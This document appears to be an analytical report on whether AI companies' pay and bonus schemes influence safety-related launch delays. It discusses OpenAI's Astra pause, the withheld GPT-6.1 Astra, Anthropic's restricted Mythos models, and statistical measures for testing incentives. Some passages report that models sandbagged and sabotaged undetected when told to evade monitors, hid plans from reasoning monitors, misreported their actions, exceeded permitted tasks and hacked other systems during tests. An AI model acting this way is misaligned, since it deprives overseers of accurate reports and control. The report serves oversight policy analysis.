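The pause also gave researchers a strong incentive unrelated to bonuses, because they couldn't carry on until someone had secured the system. Anthropic's original policy relied on the same kind of pressure. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams would have to wait "As long as it takes to get there". OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so those teams could carry on for a while as others waited, which is a reward for staff who value access to chips.

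The length of the delay is harder to determine because OpenAI had never announced a launch date. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and said it had delayed parts of both development and release. The public waited about three weeks longer if OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-August, but perhaps only a few days longer if it had planned to launch in September. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research thought that OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner after the breach.

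OpenAI also launched Astra with a weakness that testers had found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI judged this acceptable because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That may have been right, but this finding apparently didn't delay the launch, although another finding did.

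### The model OpenAI held back in September

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It misreported its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

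This is the clearest case of test results stopping a launch. OpenAI's 2025 rule, adopted after the sycophancy mistake, made deception one of the problems that could block a launch, so the rule may have worked as intended. But Jain's published remarks don't mention it, and neither Rai nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports what score the model would have needed. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard, or whether an earlier model with the same results would have passed.

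OpenAI had reputational reasons both to launch and to wait. It made the announcement the day before its developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful. But regulators and journalists had been watching it closely since July, and its chief executive had just endorsed a call to slow AI development, so a scandal over a deceptive model would have been particularly embarrassing.

Holding the model back was also less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it would have been a year earlier, because the company had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the previous week, and it said that more were coming soon. The decision would be stronger evidence of a change in priorities if OpenAI had lacked other models to sell that autumn.

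### Anthropic's restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, although its safety policy didn't require this restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card without selling the model. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less risky model.

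That explanation is plausible, and it is consistent with giving defenders a head start. But the company had other reasons to like the arrangement, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Refusing to sell a model is excellent publicity for its abilities, and serving a few partners takes far fewer chips than serving everyone.

The government decided who could have access to a later version, Mythos 5. According to announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after export controls were lifted and the government approved. An employee's bonus could hardly have changed the outcome.

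In August, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing for stock-market listings, faced the same rivals, and had models that had broken into other companies' systems during tests, so those pressures can't by themselves explain why only OpenAI announced a pause. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a new model that had just crossed a threshold in OpenAI's own framework, and its breach was more notorious.

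### Models that may never go on sale

By November, staff at both companies were discussing whether to release their most powerful models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

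These sources aren't a random sample, and the companies disputed the implication. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that costs money, and that it had delayed a recent model's early training to improve security.

Keeping a model inside the company would look like caution in any record of launches, but it doesn't remove the danger. Anthropic has said so, and the Hugging Face breach is the obvious example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore sets out safeguards for research and internal use as well as release.

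Companies and their staff also now give up less by withholding a model. An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. The staff who built those models can gain status and see their shares rise in value without a launch. Companies that reward only what they release will encourage launches, but rewarding internal achievements may give staff just as much reason to rush, with fewer outsiders able to notice.

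### No public credit for pay

The published accounts of these decisions mention failed tests, a framework threshold, breaches, public embarrassment and government action. None gives a change in bonuses, share awards or performance reviews as a reason. This is weak evidence that pay made no difference, because AI companies seldom discuss pay in public. If OpenAI had abolished launch bonuses in July, its August announcement might not have mentioned it.

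Pay could also have affected releases earlier, during testing. A reward for careful testing might lead testers to choose a different test or keep looking for another week, and so find a problem the company would otherwise have missed. If that problem stopped a launch, the company would announce the test result without explaining why the testers chose that test or kept looking.

The delays of 2026 do not prove that companies have become more careful. Models have become more dangerous, so a company that kept exactly the same standards would now delay more launches. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking and that GPT-5.6 Sol had not, so it had to meet stricter requirements for Astra under the same framework. To detect a change in caution, researchers would have to compare how a company responded to similar findings at different times.

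The public record is also skewed because companies have good reason to publicise launches they delayed for safety, but none to disclose tests they skipped. Press reports of GPT-4o's short tests and OpenAI's shrinking deadlines relied on people willing to talk. If OpenAI has since become better at keeping staff quiet, its public record will look better even if its testing hasn't improved.

### How many launches a fair test would need

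Suppose that 2% of releases cause a serious incident and that a new pay scheme halves this to 1%. To detect the difference by comparing releases with and without the scheme, researchers would need this many in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.01. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). The first bracket squared is 7.84, the second bracket is 0.0295, and the squared difference between p₁ and p₂ is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300.

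With 2,300 releases in each group, there would be only about 46 incidents without the scheme and 23 with it. At 40 major launches a year across the industry, collecting both groups would take about 115 years. Counting less serious incidents would reduce the number of releases needed. If the scheme cut those incidents from 20% of releases to 10%, researchers would need about 200 releases in each group, which would still take ten years.

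Both figures are valid only if each launch is independent evidence. But a few companies make most of the launches, and a company's launches resemble one another because the same people use the same tests. If five careful companies adopted the scheme and five careless ones didn't, the first group would have fewer incidents even if the scheme were useless, and counting more launches would not correct the mistake of crediting the scheme. The scheme's effect would be easier to measure if companies adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to safety, or agreed to draw lots to decide which of them adopted it.

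### Measures that could change sooner

Researchers could learn more quickly by studying what companies do before a launch. Measures of this behaviour don't show whether the public is safer, but a scheme that changes none of them is unlikely to be preventing many incidents.

The simplest measure is the number of days from the final model to launch. A company would record when engineers last changed the model or its safeguards and when the first outside customer could use it. Suppose this period typically varies by about 15 days either way and a scheme lengthens it by ten. Detecting that would take about 35 launches with the scheme and 35 without, which the industry could supply in under two years. A longer period isn't always better, since automated tests can save time without reducing safety, and a finished model could wait for launch without being tested. The number is therefore most useful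 alongside a list of what testers did during that period.

Another measure is the share of planned tests that staff had finished when someone approved the launch, with the reason for each unfinished test. This would reveal the kind of rushed testing that the Financial Times described, but it would not have caught the sycophancy problem, because OpenAI hadn't planned a test for it. Companies should also publish which dangers they tested for, so that outsiders can point out what is missing.

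Launches delayed by a finding are closer to what safety rewards are supposed to achieve. Counting delays alone would be misleading, because the number will rise as models become more dangerous. It is better to record, for every serious finding before launch, whether the company delayed, restricted, repaired or cancelled the model, or launched it regardless. In an invented example, testers make ten serious findings in the year before a scheme begins, and two lead to a delay. The next year they make 12, and six lead to a delay. That rise from 20% to 50% would be encouraging, but with so few findings it could still be chance.

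A company could inflate this measure by setting an unrealistically early release date and then announcing a delay. To prevent that, it could confidentially give an outside auditor its planned date before testing starts and explain every later change. This record would have settled how long OpenAI delayed Astra.

Anyone can already check the last measure, whether the company published its safety report on launch day.

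| Model | Launch | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

These four models come from three companies and don't show a trend, since the first three are in the table only because people complained about their late or missing reports.

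A report published on time can still be thin or wrong. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day and later logged its changes to the card, including a correction on 22 September to health test results that a wrong setting had distorted (OpenAI, 2026). A public log like this is a good sign. If a company punished staff for every correction, it would soon have fewer corrections and less accurate reports.

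All four measures should also apply when a company's own staff first use a model widely, since the Hugging Face breach happened before any launch and some models may never be launched. To connect the results to pay, a company would also have to publish when it changed its bonuses or reviews and which teams the change covered. It could first apply the change to half its launch teams, chosen at random, and have an auditor compare the two halves after a year.
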